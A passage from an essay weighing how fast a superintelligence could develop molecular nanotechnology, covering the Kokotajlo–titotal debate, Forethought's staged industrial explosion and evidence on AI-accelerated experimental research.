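They reply that better thinking would also shorten the rest of the work. A superintelligence could notice that old data already contain an answer, run many rough tests in parallel, or build a device that works whichever of ten guesses is right. They cite the Human Genome Project, which mapped most of the genome in its last two years and finished two years early because its scientists kept improving their methods. They also point out that engineers take far more care over a space probe than over software, because they cannot easily fix a probe after launch.

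Thought can sometimes replace trials. Suppose a tool makes a mistake only when heat carries it over a barrier 0.1 eV higher than the one for the intended reaction. At 77 K this would happen about once in 3.5 million attempts, so measuring the rate directly would take tens of millions of trials. At room temperature it would happen about once in 50. A few hundred trials at each of several temperatures would reveal the barrier, and the experimenter could then calculate the rate at 77 K. This calculation would miss any failure with a different cause, such as a stray molecule on the surface. A more intelligent experimenter would think of more such causes, but would still have to check for them.

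Yudkowsky and Soares's most ambitious example is general relativity. They say that eight years passed before the theory was tested on new data, during the eclipse of 1919, but that careful thinkers could already tell it was right because it explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. The eight years seem to run from Einstein's 1911 calculation, which predicted only half the true bending of starlight and which he corrected in 1915 by theory alone. The example shows that old data can sometimes settle a new question. But it relied on centuries of observations of Mercury, and no one has yet recorded how a half-built diamond part behaves.

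In their supplement on nanotechnology, their best guess is that the task is "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that the testing won't take very long. The space probe example is a reason for some caution, because engineers test a probe's components at length on the ground before launch.

### The exchange between Kokotajlo and titotal

After titotal published the essay on diamondoid bacteria in September 2023, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it missed the main issue. He was less interested in what human scientists could do than in whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory within a few years. He broke this into smaller questions, which titotal answered.

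| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Is a self-copying nanofactory of diamond-like material possible? | About 80% | 0–10% |
| Is some self-copying machine beyond present life possible, in any material? | About 95% | Above 95% |
| If so, could a galactic empire of superintelligences build it in a million years? | Of course | Almost certainly |
| What would hold back superintelligences on Earth? | Experimental data or computing power | Probably experiments |
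| Could a million of them do it in a few years? | About 50% | Probably not |

They agreed less about the second row than it appears from the numbers, because they had different machines in mind. Kokotajlo meant one dramatically more impressive and more programmable than any organism. titotal meant anything more impressive than bacteria and viruses, and did not know how much more impressive a machine could be.

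titotal and Kokotajlo disagreed about diamond. titotal argued that one unworkable step would ruin the whole process, and that the calculations had already shown possible problems, such as tools sticking together. Kokotajlo thought the failure of an early proposal was little evidence of what a much better designer could find. He gave only about a 5% chance that the first powerful nanofactory would be diamond-like, because some other material might be good enough and much easier to use.

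CBN's results are a reason to raise titotal's figure somewhat, because titotal wrote in 2023 that depositing even a single pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard. But the results are for silicon and leave the later steps untested, so they don't by themselves justify a figure anywhere near 80%.

titotal's estimate of at least 60 years assumed the current rate of research. Finishing in three years would mean going 20 times faster, so the work that no amount of thinking could speed up would have to fit into 5% of the original time. titotal thought this unlikely, because human laboratory staff would work at a human pace, and an automated laboratory would itself probably take more than a few years to build. Kokotajlo thought that with a cooperative nation to help, the superintelligences might build one in a year or two, and that human workers under their direction need not be slow.

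Kokotajlo also asked how much of each input the task would need, and suggested spreading the estimate over many powers of ten. Suppose the task needs between one and a million times as much experiment as people have done so far, with each tenfold step equally likely. Superintelligences that could do 1,000 times as much would then have a 50% chance of success, and those that could do only ten times as much would have a 17% chance. The number of superintelligences matters less in this calculation than the number of microscopes, vacuum chambers and robots they control. Kokotajlo admitted that his 50% had no firm basis, and said that titotal's numbers were no better.

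### Robots before nanofactories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect that equipment to come first. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which carries the label of a rough research note, they divide the growth of an AI-run economy into three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots, doubling in number about once a year at first.
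3. Very small machines build a wide range of structures, which is the stage they call nanotechnology.

They put nanotechnology last partly because smaller machines can copy themselves faster, so industry would keep shrinking its machines as it approached the limits of larger ones. They also note that some technologies may not advance much faster until there is more equipment for experiments.

Growth in the second stage would speed up as robots became cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, starting from one doubling a year, nine doublings would take five and a quarter years and multiply the number of robots by about 500. On those figures, a shortage of laboratories would not last long after the second stage began.

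The order of the stages is not certain. Forethought allows that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology quickly without an industrial boom first, as Yudkowsky's scenario requires. The stages are still useful for correcting arguments that assume a superintelligence would have either today's laboratories or a finished nanofactory, and that ignore what could come between them.

### Where AI has already sped up research

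AI systems have advanced fastest where a computer can check their answers. During 2026 they solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they now write and test large amounts of software. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) explains that a proof written in a formal language such as Lean can be checked automatically, so an AI can learn whether an attempt worked and try again without waiting for anyone. Other fields will see similar gains only if they can remove delays in testing.

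These results support Yudkowsky and Soares's point that long-standing human failure is weak evidence that a problem will resist a better thinker. Much of the design work for an assembler is also mathematics and software. But the results don't show that the physical part would go as fast, because a program can show that a tool releases its carbon in a model but can't certify that a real tool will.

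In research that requires real-world tests, AI has sped up producing ideas more than testing them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies validating AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes experimental validation as still slow and expensive.

Biomedical research shows the same imbalance. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* reports that two AI systems, Co-Scientist and Robin, took hours to do reading, hypothesis refinement and data interpretation that would take a team weeks or months. Forecasts for the whole research process are less dramatic. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as predicting that AI will compress 50–100 years of biology and medicine into five to ten, though the paper's own view is mixed.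 Such a tenfold speedup would reduce titotal's 60 years to six.

Testing is a bottleneck partly because present AI produces many ideas that are not worth testing. A superintelligence would discard more of them beforehand. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that once reasoning is abundant, the important choice is which simulation or test to run next. One that rules out a whole family of designs can be more useful than one that improves a single design. But any designer would still have to prepare clean surfaces, cool the microscope and wait for the result, and could save time on these steps only with better machines or more of them.

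Automated laboratories could provide such machines, though early results were mixed. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that a robotic laboratory in California had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists then re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials, because its automated analysis had misidentified many of the products. The robots had sped up making samples more than identifying them reliably. A better analyst, human or artificial, might have caught the mistakes from the same data.

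Software that controls a scanning probe microscope can also learn from its own trials. In *Autonomous robotic nanofabrication with reinforcement learning*, Leinen, Esders and colleagues (2020) had software pull single molecules out of a layer on a silver surface. If the tip pulled along the wrong path, its bond to the molecule broke before the molecule came free. This is a small version of the difficulty a molecular tool faces when two bonds compete. No one could calculate the right path in advance, so the software tried different paths on the real surface and learned from its failures how to free the molecules.
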